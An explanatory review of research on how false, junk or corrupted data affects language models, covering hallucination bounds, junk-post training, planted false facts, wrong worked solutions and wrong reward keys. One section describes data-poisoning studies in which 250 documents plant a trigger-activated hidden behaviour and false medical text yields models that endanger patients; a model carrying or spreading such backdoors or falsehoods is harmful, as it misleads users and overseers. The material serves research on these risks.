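Krestnikov tried to calculate the full share for a smaller set of paragraphs with one name each. Each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. To check the method, he also tested models trained on the same Wikipedia text without any swaps. These should have scored near 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. A small model assigns a little probability to each of thousands of wrong names, and the total far exceeds the probability of the right one. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the finding about systematic errors, but it cannot show whether models prefer the truth when the errors are random.

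### Errors after training on correct text

Those models had seen only unaltered text and still gave most of their probability to wrong names. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even if the training text contains no mistakes, a pretrained model will unavoidably make some errors about facts that lack repeated support in the text, such as one-off details. Recurring regularities such as grammar do not have this problem. A false answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the training text was false.

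The proof connects generating answers with a simpler task, which is recognising whether a given answer is valid. Suppose each question has a few valid answers and many plausible wrong ones. In the recognition task, half of the items are valid pairs of question and answer, drawn as they occur in the training text. The other half combine a question with a wrong answer chosen uniformly at random. A language model can do this task with a simple rule: accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then

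err ≥ 2 × err_rec − k/K − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a wrong answer, err_rec is its error rate on the recognition task, and k is the largest number of valid answers that any question has. The calibration term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The model can fail at recognition by accepting wrong answers or rejecting valid ones. If it accepts a wrong answer, it generates that answer with a probability above 1/K, but the answer makes up at most 1/(2K) of the recognition items for its question. The answer therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the recognition error rate. If the model rejects valid answers, those answers have some total probability in the training text, and a calibrated model has to give about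 the same total to answers with a probability of at most 1/K. Valid answers can account for at most k/K of that total, because there are at most k of them, and the rest goes to wrong answers.

When a model is asked for a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so k/K is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20% of the recognition items, then by the bound it will generate wrong answers at a rate of at least 39% minus δ.

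The bound depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the answers above the threshold had too little total probability, scaling them all up by the same factor would lower the loss, and training usually makes such easy improvements. Later stages of training have other objectives and can make δ large.

Recognition can be hard because the model is too simple. A model that predicts from only the last two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". If the versions with "she" and "he" are equally common, the model will complete these sentences wrongly at least half the time, even if its training text contains no errors.

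It can also be hard because the facts follow no pattern. Suppose every birthday is random and unrelated to the others, and the training text contains N statements of them. Let s be the share of these statements that concern a person whose birthday appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements but only 8% for a million. For 10,000 statements, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

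In the proof, the errors come from people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The proof still works if the model has memorised every birthday in its training text, including those that appear only once. The share of birthdays that appear only once matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday the model hasn't seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all.

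The result also assumes that the model answers unfamiliar questions as often as its training text would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* stresses that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining when it is uncertain. A program that looked up birthdays in a correct table and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never give a wrong date. It would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so δ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

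## Low-quality text and repeated falsehoods in training

Web posts can be poor training material even when they contain no mistakes. For example, a model trained on thousands of short jokes or slogans in capital letters gets little practice in explaining anything. Widely repeated false claims are a different problem, because they can be clear and well written. Ordinary training does not filter them out, as Krestnikov's results with systematic errors showed.

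### Training on short, popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect of poor text on four already trained language models. They used Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, another model classified posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or superficial topics. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

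The researchers trained each model further on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, going through them three times. They varied the share of junk, then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 general instructions so that a failure to follow instructions would not distort the scores. One test, ARC-Challenge, consists of grade-school science questions, which the models answered after a request to think step by step. Another, RULER, asks for information that is hidden in a long text or spread across it. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition:

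| Share of junk | Science questions | Long-text tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 89.7% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 71.0% |

The largest drop, from 86.3% to 22.4%, was on a long-text task that requires finding every variable with a given value.

Junk posts selected by the quality definition, the one that covers misinformation, did less harm. Llama's science score fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when all the posts were junk, but it was 77.6% when a fifth of the text came from better posts. False content is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the damage in the table. The other models lost less than Llama. Under the engagement definition, Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.5 points on the science questions between no junk and all junk, and Qwen3 4B, a model trained to reason at length, lost 3.9 points.

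Xing and colleagues had a model classify Llama's wrong answers and found that the most common problem was answering without reasoning first. This happened in 84% of the failures after junk training. It also happened in more than 70% of the failures of both the original model and the one trained on comparison posts, so junk training mostly made an existing tendency more frequent.

Asking Llama to criticise and revise its own answers made it skip fewer reasoning steps, but it made even more errors than before, so it may have lost more than the habit of writing out steps. Criticism from a stronger model worked better, and after six rounds Llama skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. However, the stronger model also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so this result does not show that Llama had kept its own reasoning ability.

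More training recovered only part of the loss. After fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions instead of 5,000, the best models were still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on the long-text tests. Based on the scores in the main experiment, they regained about 3 of the 20 points lost on science and 14 of the 23 lost on long texts. Further training on ordinary web text helped less. Xing and colleagues chose general-purpose data for both kinds of further training, so examples of careful reasoning might have helped more.

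### Junk, short text or further training

Part of the damage doesn't require junk at all. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text and on randomly chosen posts:

| Text used for further training | Science, with reasoning | Science, without reasoning | Long-text tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 47.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6% | 45.2% | 90.3% |
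| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1% | 46.2% | 89.7% |
| Random posts | 66.8% | 42.3% | 76.4% |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2% | 41.6% | 71.0% |

When the model reasoned before answering the science questions, training on ordinary web text lowered its score by 10.6 points, about half the loss from training on junk (short, popular posts). Random posts did no more harm than web text, while junk posts lowered the score by about another 10 points. When the model answered without reasoning, random and junk posts gave nearly the same score. The extra harm from junk posts therefore seems to be mainly to how the model writes out its reasoning, and less to what it knows about science.

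Training on ordinary web text lowered the long-text test scores only slightly, but training on random social-media posts caused about three quarters of the drop. About half of all the posts had no more than 30 tokens, so the model trained on very short texts at this stage. The shift to short social-media text probably explains most of the drop.

Post length doesn't fully explain the reasoning result. When the researchers selected posts only by length, models trained on short posts and models trained on long ones differed by 10.0 points on the science questions. When they selected only by popularity, the gap between models trained on popular posts and those trained on ignored ones was 16.6 points. It is unclear why popularity matters. The short, popular posts contained more anger and negative sentiment than the comparison posts, but no experiment tested whether this affected the models' reasoning.

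The damage also depended on the learning rate, which scales how much each batch of text changes the weights. With a rate ten times higher, the long-text score fell to 11.6% after junk and to 40.3% after the comparison posts. With a rate ten times lower, the scores were 87.6% and 91.9%. Junk was worse at every rate, but training at a high rate can evidently do severe damage even when the text is harmless.

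All of this concerns text added at the end of a model's training, and poor text may do much less harm when it is mixed in from the start. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that adding unfiltered data kept improving models that were large enough and trained for long enough. However, it measured average loss, which could hide a decline in reasoning.

According to the same paper, false documents may do little harm to common knowledge because accurate ones outnumber them. For the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a search of web data found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answer as contradicting it.

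### False capitals in a guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, made false statements outnumber true ones for a few facts. They trained eight language models further on short statements about capital cities. For each of 11 target countries, the smallest models' training text contained 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." The false statements made up about 35% of this text, far more than any real collection would contain. Control models received 1,000 extra true statements per country in place of the false ones.

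The direct test compared the scores a model gave to the true and false capitals as completions of a sentence. The false capital scored higher 95.8% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

To see whether the models would also use the false capital, Tian and Rizoiu had them answer questions in a guessing game. Each round has eight cities, including the true and the false capital. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of seven answers that would be right if it were the capital. A fixed rule then picks the city whose pattern best matches the model's answers, so the choice depends only on those answers. Any two patterns differ on four questions, which lets the rule correct one wrong answer.

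The table gives the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen, control | False capital chosen, false training | True capital chosen, control | True capital chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
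| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Across all eight models, training on falsehoods raised the rate of choosing the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 points over the controls. Qwen3.5 9B preferred the false capital in nearly every direct comparison but still chose the true one in 96% of games.

Training on falsehoods also led to choices of unrelated cities. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the combined pattern can be closest to a third city.

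The controls matter because training on true statements can also damage a model. In a separate study, a Llama model trained on true statements answered every direct question correctly but responded to all 768 decision prompts by repeating the same passage. Qwen3.5 9B's MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 73.3% after training on a true capital and to 73.0% after training on a false one. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the extra training itself, and a broad test like MMLU would be almost useless for detecting the false capital.

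### Recalling a claim and reasoning with it

The smallest model favoured the false capital every time in the direct test and 94.5% of the time when choosing among eight city names. The false claim had less influence when a single yes-or-no question separated the true capital from the false one. The model then favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models.

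The rule of the game explains most of the remaining drop, to 21.3%. The false capital normally beats the true one only if at least three of the four questions that separate them favour it. If each does so independently with probability 0.424, the chance is

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

This leaves out ties and the other six cities, but it suggests that the main loss came earlier, when the task changed from naming a capital to judging whether the capital belonged to a group.

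A likely reason is the narrow form of the training text. The statements followed only five templates and were 8 to 20 tokens long, and the direct test also asked the model to complete a sentence. A model can learn to finish "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" without changing how it answers other questions about France. Slocum and colleagues trained on long, varied documents, and their models did use the false claims in indirect tasks.

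The direct test also exaggerates the strength of the false claim, because it counts even a narrow lead on every question as a 100% preference. In a related set of runs with the same number of false statements, the two smallest models gave the false capital an average of only 57% to 61% of the combined score for the two cities.

A false fact can also affect more answers when the model writes it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the model had to name the capital first, 63 of 231 answers followed from the false city. For example, one copy named London as the capital of France and then gave the pound sterling as the currency. When the model gave only the final answer, just one of 231 did. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can recall that France uses the euro without recalling its capital.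 Still, it suggests that a stored falsehood can spread when the model writes it into its reasoning trace, because the next step continues from that text.

False statements in training can affect a model's decisions even when it still answers a direct question correctly. After training with only 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but that preference had become very weak. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 rounds in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

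Correcting the fact can even leave the model worse at the game. Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about the target countries with false ones, then later trained the same models on the true statements. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game fell from above 80% to 10.8%, slightly below guessing. Control models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

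In all three runs of one small model, the yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the questions. The false capitals had not returned, since they made up only 25 of 825 choices. In another study, which kept the true statements in the text beside the false ones, accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

### The bushfire posts

With real misinformation, the gap was reversed, and the models kept repeating the false story after they stopped giving the false number. Police in New South Wales announced in January 2020 that 183 people had faced legal action during the bushfire season, 24 of them on charges of deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

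Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages with the false version, which made up 1.8% of the training text. Other copies received corrected passages or neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and news briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Arrests for arson appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false passages, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected passages and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183 arrests. One briefing reported 13 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed it.

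New passages combined each number with each wording to separate their effects. The wording alone was enough for the model to learn the false story. Passages about arrests led to claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Passages about charges never led to such claims, even with the false number.

The researchers also asked how many people had faced charges over deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training on the false passages continued, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but the number of wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is also far too high.

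The evidence for a lasting false story is stronger than the evidence for a lasting false sense of scale. The model may have lost the exact number but retained that it was large. However, wrong results also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68 of 96, and those models often gave 133 too. All the models had also been given true passages about the 183 people who faced legal action, and none gave the correct figure of 24 at the end.

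### Why percentages can mislead

The bushfire passages made up 1.8% of the text and changed the model's account of the fires, while the false capitals made up about 35%. Far smaller shares can have an effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and finding that 250 harmful documents worked about equally well at every size tested. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the effect had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,500 documents.

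The documents trained a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, which is different from a false belief. Ordinary text rarely contains the phrase, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples that counteract the behaviour. By contrast, adding ordinary text about France usually adds statements that its capital is Paris. The constant number may therefore not apply to false claims about well-known facts.

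For such claims, the share of false statements among those on the same point is probably more informative than their share of the whole training text. In the capital experiment, with 500 false statements and 465 true ones, the two smallest models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000 false statements, they preferred it every time. On an obscure topic with 50 true documents, 100 false ones would be two thirds of the relevant documents, even if they were only a few parts per billion of the whole collection. For an invented condition such as bixonimania, all the documents may at first be false.

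A small percentage of a training dataset can also be a large amount of text. Daniel Alber and colleagues inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that a share of 0.001% increased the risk of medical harm. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text, that share would be 59 million tokens.

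## Fine-tuning on wrong worked solutions

A worked solution contains a method as well as an answer, so a model could learn something useful from it even if the answer is wrong. Developers often fine-tune a small model on solutions from a stronger one, and they normally discard those with wrong final answers. It isn't clear how much this filtering matters. In some experiments, models trained only on wrong solutions did almost as well as models trained on right ones, but in others, wrong solutions left a model worse than it was before training.

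### Wrong solutions from a capable model

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 mathematics problems and had the model Qwen3 4B attempt each one 16 times. A program compared the final answers with the stored ones, which gave 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on one set or the other and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests. These are the results with the standard training objective:

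| Model | Before fine-tuning | After right traces | After wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, pretrained only | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, pretrained only | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these models and two training objectives, accuracy after wrong traces was 97.7% of accuracy after right ones. That ratio includes whatever the models could already do before fine-tuning. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement that remains:

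(accuracy after wrong traces − accuracy before) / (accuracy after right traces − accuracy before)

This share averaged 94.7%, though it was only 79% for the Llama model in the table. Apart from the difference in answers, the wrong set was 16% larger and contained more attempts at problems that were hard for Qwen3 4B. The results were similar when the traces came from Gemma 3 12B, a model from another family.

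Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct. One of them was an attempt at the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. The fractions equal (k + 1)/k with k running from 1 to 501, so nearly everything cancels and the product is 502. The wrong trace used k from 2 to 502, so it gave 503/2 even though the cancellation was correct. Yu and colleagues' result therefore applies to local slips and not to reasoning that fails completely.

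Discarding wrong solutions can lower scores when there are few right ones. With only 512 right traces, adding five wrong traces for each right one raised the smallest model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, compared training on 1,000 unfiltered traces with training on only the 421 that had right answers. The unfiltered set led to higher scores on two competition tests, 50.0% against 43.3% on one and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other.

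Each of those tests has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on the first and six on the second. The filtered set was also less than half the size of the unfiltered one and had lost many of the long traces on difficult problems. The comparison therefore shows that filtering lowered the scores, but not that wrong answers are harmless in themselves. Fan and colleagues were training the model to reason more briefly, and it had scored 73.3% on the first test before any of this training.

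### Learning methods or learning facts

Yu and colleagues propose that long traces mainly teach a model ways of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through many steps. In their account, the model then applies these methods to facts it already knows, so a wrong fact in a trace does little damage.

In one test of this idea, Yu and colleagues gave the models problems from their training data. A model that had memorised the wrong solutions should do badly on these. Instead, the accuracy of the pretrained Qwen3 4B rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. The model evidently did not memorise wrong answers on a large scale, but the reason may be simpler than the one they give. Different attempts at a problem can go wrong in different ways, so no single wrong answer may have been common enough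 for the model to learn.

In the other test, Yu and colleagues trained each of two larger models on many solutions to problems it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, so the problems held little new information. There were only 444 such problems for one model and 643 for the other, but this training helped about as much as training on solutions to 3,000 random problems. New answers therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The test did not compare right with wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how many errors a trace can contain and still teach a useful method.

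An earlier experiment damaged the content of the steps and their order separately. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on about 4,600 long traces and averaged its scores over four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
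| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training, while wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points. But training on right answers had raised the score by only 9.6 points, so wrong answers removed a third of the benefit.

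Another explanation for the digit results is that random errors average out. When a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% plus a tenth of 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally common. One would therefore expect the model to tolerate 70% replacement and collapse at 100% even if the content of the steps matters a great deal.

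A trace can also help without teaching a method. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on problems whose correct steps a program could generate. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. These were small formal tasks, but the results show that improvement after training on wrong traces does not prove that the model learned from the sound steps in them.

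### Solutions that are wrong throughout

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much error a model can tolerate. They had Gemma 2 27B write ordinary solutions to competition-style school problems, then sorted them by final answer. They also instructed it to write completely flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The right answer is 3. The flawed solution finds 0.75 lemons per gallon, multiplies this by the square root of 24 for no reason, later divides by the cube root of 4, and ends with 9.26.

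The researchers fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma 2 2B on different sets of solutions. The last four sets in the table mix flawed solutions with ones that reached the right answer. A lower loss at the start of training means the text was closer to what the model might have written itself.

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | – |
| Human-written, right | 17% | 0.86 |
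| Model-written, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Training on ordinary wrong solutions raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for correct ones. When three quarters of the solutions were completely flawed, training no longer helped, and when all of them were, the model did worse than without any training. Each figure is the best score from a training run, on a test of 500 problems, so differences of one or two points, such as the lead of wrong model-written solutions over correct human-written ones, mean little. The fall from 23% to 8% is much too large to be chance.

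Ordinary wrong solutions were less useful in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma 2 2B solved 36% of puzzles after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Two other models showed similar gaps. One wrong solution, which was supposed to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, ended with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63 = 31. The individual calculations in such an attempt can be correct, but it gives no example of finding the right combination, which is the hard part of the puzzle.

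### One error in every solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions. They collected wrong traces from a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and sorted the mistakes into six types. A program then added mistakes of these types to 6,913 human-written solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of the students with brown eyes have black hair. Six students have both. The question is how many students there are in total, and the correct solution takes two steps:

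1. 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes
2. 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in total

The program inserts what Misra and colleagues call a hallucination error by changing the 6 in the first step to a random number, here 8. It recalculates the step as 8 × 2 = 16 and replaces every later 12 with 16. The second step becomes 16 × 3/2 = 24, and the final answer changes to 24. The wording stays the same and both calculations are correct, but the solution no longer fits the question.

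The same problem with each type of error looks like this:

| Type of error | Change | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6 × 2 gives 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Hallucination | 6 becomes 8 | 24 |
| Operator | 12 × 3/2 becomes 12 × 3 × 2 | 72 |
| Operand | The second step starts from 2 instead of 12 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 becomes 6 × 2 × 6 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3/2 becomes 12 × 3 | 36 |

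Misra and colleagues placed each of the six types of error in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions, in steps of 10 percentage points. They also varied whether the trace, the final answer, or both were wrong. This made 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 combinations, and a run on clean solutions brought the total to 361.

A question counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. OLMo solved 43.61% of questions after fine-tuning on clean solutions and an average of 13.80% when every solution contained an error. Before fine-tuning, it had solved 21.99% with a single attempt, so the fully corrupted data made it worse.

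Part of the fall does not reflect worse reasoning, though. The most harmful combination was a correct trace followed by a wrong final answer. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would solve every problem but report a different number and score zero. The 13.80% average includes runs trained on this combination. Wrong traces with correct final answers did the least harm, and errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last.

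### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The kind of error affects how well the fine-tuned model performs. Chandra and colleagues used one model to write both the ordinary wrong solutions and the completely flawed ones, then trained the same small model on each set. Accuracy was 19% after training on the ordinary wrong solutions and 8% after training on the completely flawed ones. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared errors added to a finished trace with errors that spread through the steps after them. Fine-tuned models withstood high levels of the isolated errors but struggled with lower levels of the errors that spread.

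This seems to explain why Misra and colleagues found so much damage, since their program carried each error through to the answer. But the wrong starting value in Yu and colleagues' product also affected everything after it. The length of the traces may matter more. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, so a trace with one error could still contain many useful steps, whereas the solution about brown eyes has only two steps.

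The inserted errors were also more regular. Within each run, they were all of one type and in one position, so a model could learn a rule such as leaving a number out of the first equation. Hallucination errors, which used random numbers, did do less harm than the other types, but calculation errors were also random and did not show the same advantage. None of these experiments varied the regularity of the errors while keeping everything else fixed.

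There is only weak evidence that a stronger starting model is better at ignoring mistakes. The lowest-scoring model in Yu and colleagues' table kept 97% of its improvement with wrong traces, more than Llama, which started 10.6 points higher. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found the opposite pattern with puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on wrong answers alone, with no steps, improved Llama 3 8B but not the more capable GPT-4o mini. The two models had different amounts of training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of strength either.

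Misra and colleagues tested only one model, with a billion parameters, and the largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion. All of these models are small by present standards, and most of the problems came from school or competition mathematics. Right solutions might help a large model less, and wrong ones might harm it more, if it already solves such problems reliably.

Chandra and colleagues think closeness to the model's own style matters more. To test this, they had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human-written solutions without changing the mathematics. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 2 9B. But the paraphrases were only slightly easier for the smaller model to predict, so another change in the wording may have helped.

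Closeness could explain why human-written solutions did relatively badly, but it can't explain the decline with flawed ones. The completely flawed set had almost the same starting loss as the set with right answers (0.59 compared with 0.57), yet accuracy after training on it was 15 points lower. Closeness also doesn't explain the damage in Misra and colleagues' experiment, where the clean and corrupted solutions shared nearly all their wording. Loss is also an imperfect measure of suitability. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that traces from one model gave a much lower training loss than traces from another but worse results on new problems.

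The last possible reason is that a final answer may not reflect the quality of the reasoning before it. Chandra and colleagues checked a few of Gemma 2 27B's solutions by hand. Four of ten solutions with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning, and six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. In one problem, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain conditions. It counted the same three options three times, missed the other six, and still reached the correct total of 9.

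Mislabelling may be even more common in another experiment. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on either right or wrong mathematics traces. The two resulting models scored the same on mathematics, but on tests of general reasoning the one trained on wrong traces averaged 66.2% and the other 51.4%. Another model classified the errors in the wrong traces and put 2,599 of 3,660 in a category called "Evaluation System". If the name means that the answer check was at fault, most of the traces labelled wrong may have been right.

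With labels this unreliable, traces marked "right" and "wrong" can contain similar reasoning, so they could teach a model similar things. The labels in Misra and colleagues' data were certain because the program had made every error. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Testing this would require sorting natural traces by the soundness of each step, which none of these experiments did on a large scale.

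### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues reversed most of the damage from inserted errors by training the fine-tuned models further with RLVR on GSM8K, using a correct answer key. Before this stage, the worst of the models fine-tuned on corrupted solutions solved almost no problems. RLVR returned average accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. The model fine-tuned on clean solutions reached 60.71%, and the worst of the others scored 1.83 points lower.

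Fine-tuning on wrong solutions evidently changed what the model wrote without destroying its ability to find right answers. Even rare successes let RLVR begin reinforcing better attempts. If a model had learned to give a wrong answer after a correct trace, only its last line had to change. A second round of fine-tuning may be less effective than RLVR. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, found that models trained on false answers and reasoning could later regain much, but not all, of their performance.

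Some fine-tuning before RLVR was still useful, even when the examples had very little content. Misra and colleagues wrote three-line examples that contained a single addition, such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26", followed by the final answer 26. After fine-tuning on only eight of these incorrect examples, RLVR brought the model to 69.30%, compared with 35.00% without any fine-tuning.

The false sums showed the model where to put its reasoning and how to mark its final answer, and the scoring program accepted only answers in exactly that format. The sums can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. Misra and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning supplies the form of a solution and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. They also suspect that training on thousands of full solutions narrows the range of methods a model tries afterwards, which would explain why the eight examples worked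 better than the complete clean dataset.

The exact size of that advantage is uncertain. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, and false sums are unlikely to really be 8 points better than correct ones, so the results may vary considerably from run to run. But almost all the other sets of short examples, right or wrong, also beat all 361 models trained on full solutions. The differences were much smaller when the model had more attempts at each question. With 32 attempts, the model that had not been fine-tuned solved 80.1% of the problems at least once, and no other starting point did more than 10 points better.

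## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

Misra and colleagues used RLVR with a correct answer key to repair models fine-tuned on corrupted solutions. A wrong key gives the model no text to imitate, so it can mislead the model only through wrong rewards for attempts the model makes.

### One update with a right and a wrong key

Most experiments on wrong keys use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

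Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and four attempts end in 12, 15, 15 and 9. With the right key, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73. Other keys give very different updates:

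| Answer in the key | Attempt ending in 12 | Each attempt ending in 15 | Attempt ending in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 15 (wrong) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key contains 15, the update reinforces a common mistake and makes the right answer less likely. If it contains 40, all attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem and the only harm is wasted computation. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key active if the model can produce the key's answer and inactive if it can't.

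### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In 2025, it seemed that the answer key might hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
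| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all attempts) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

To make the wrong answer keys, the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, so the keys were active by design.

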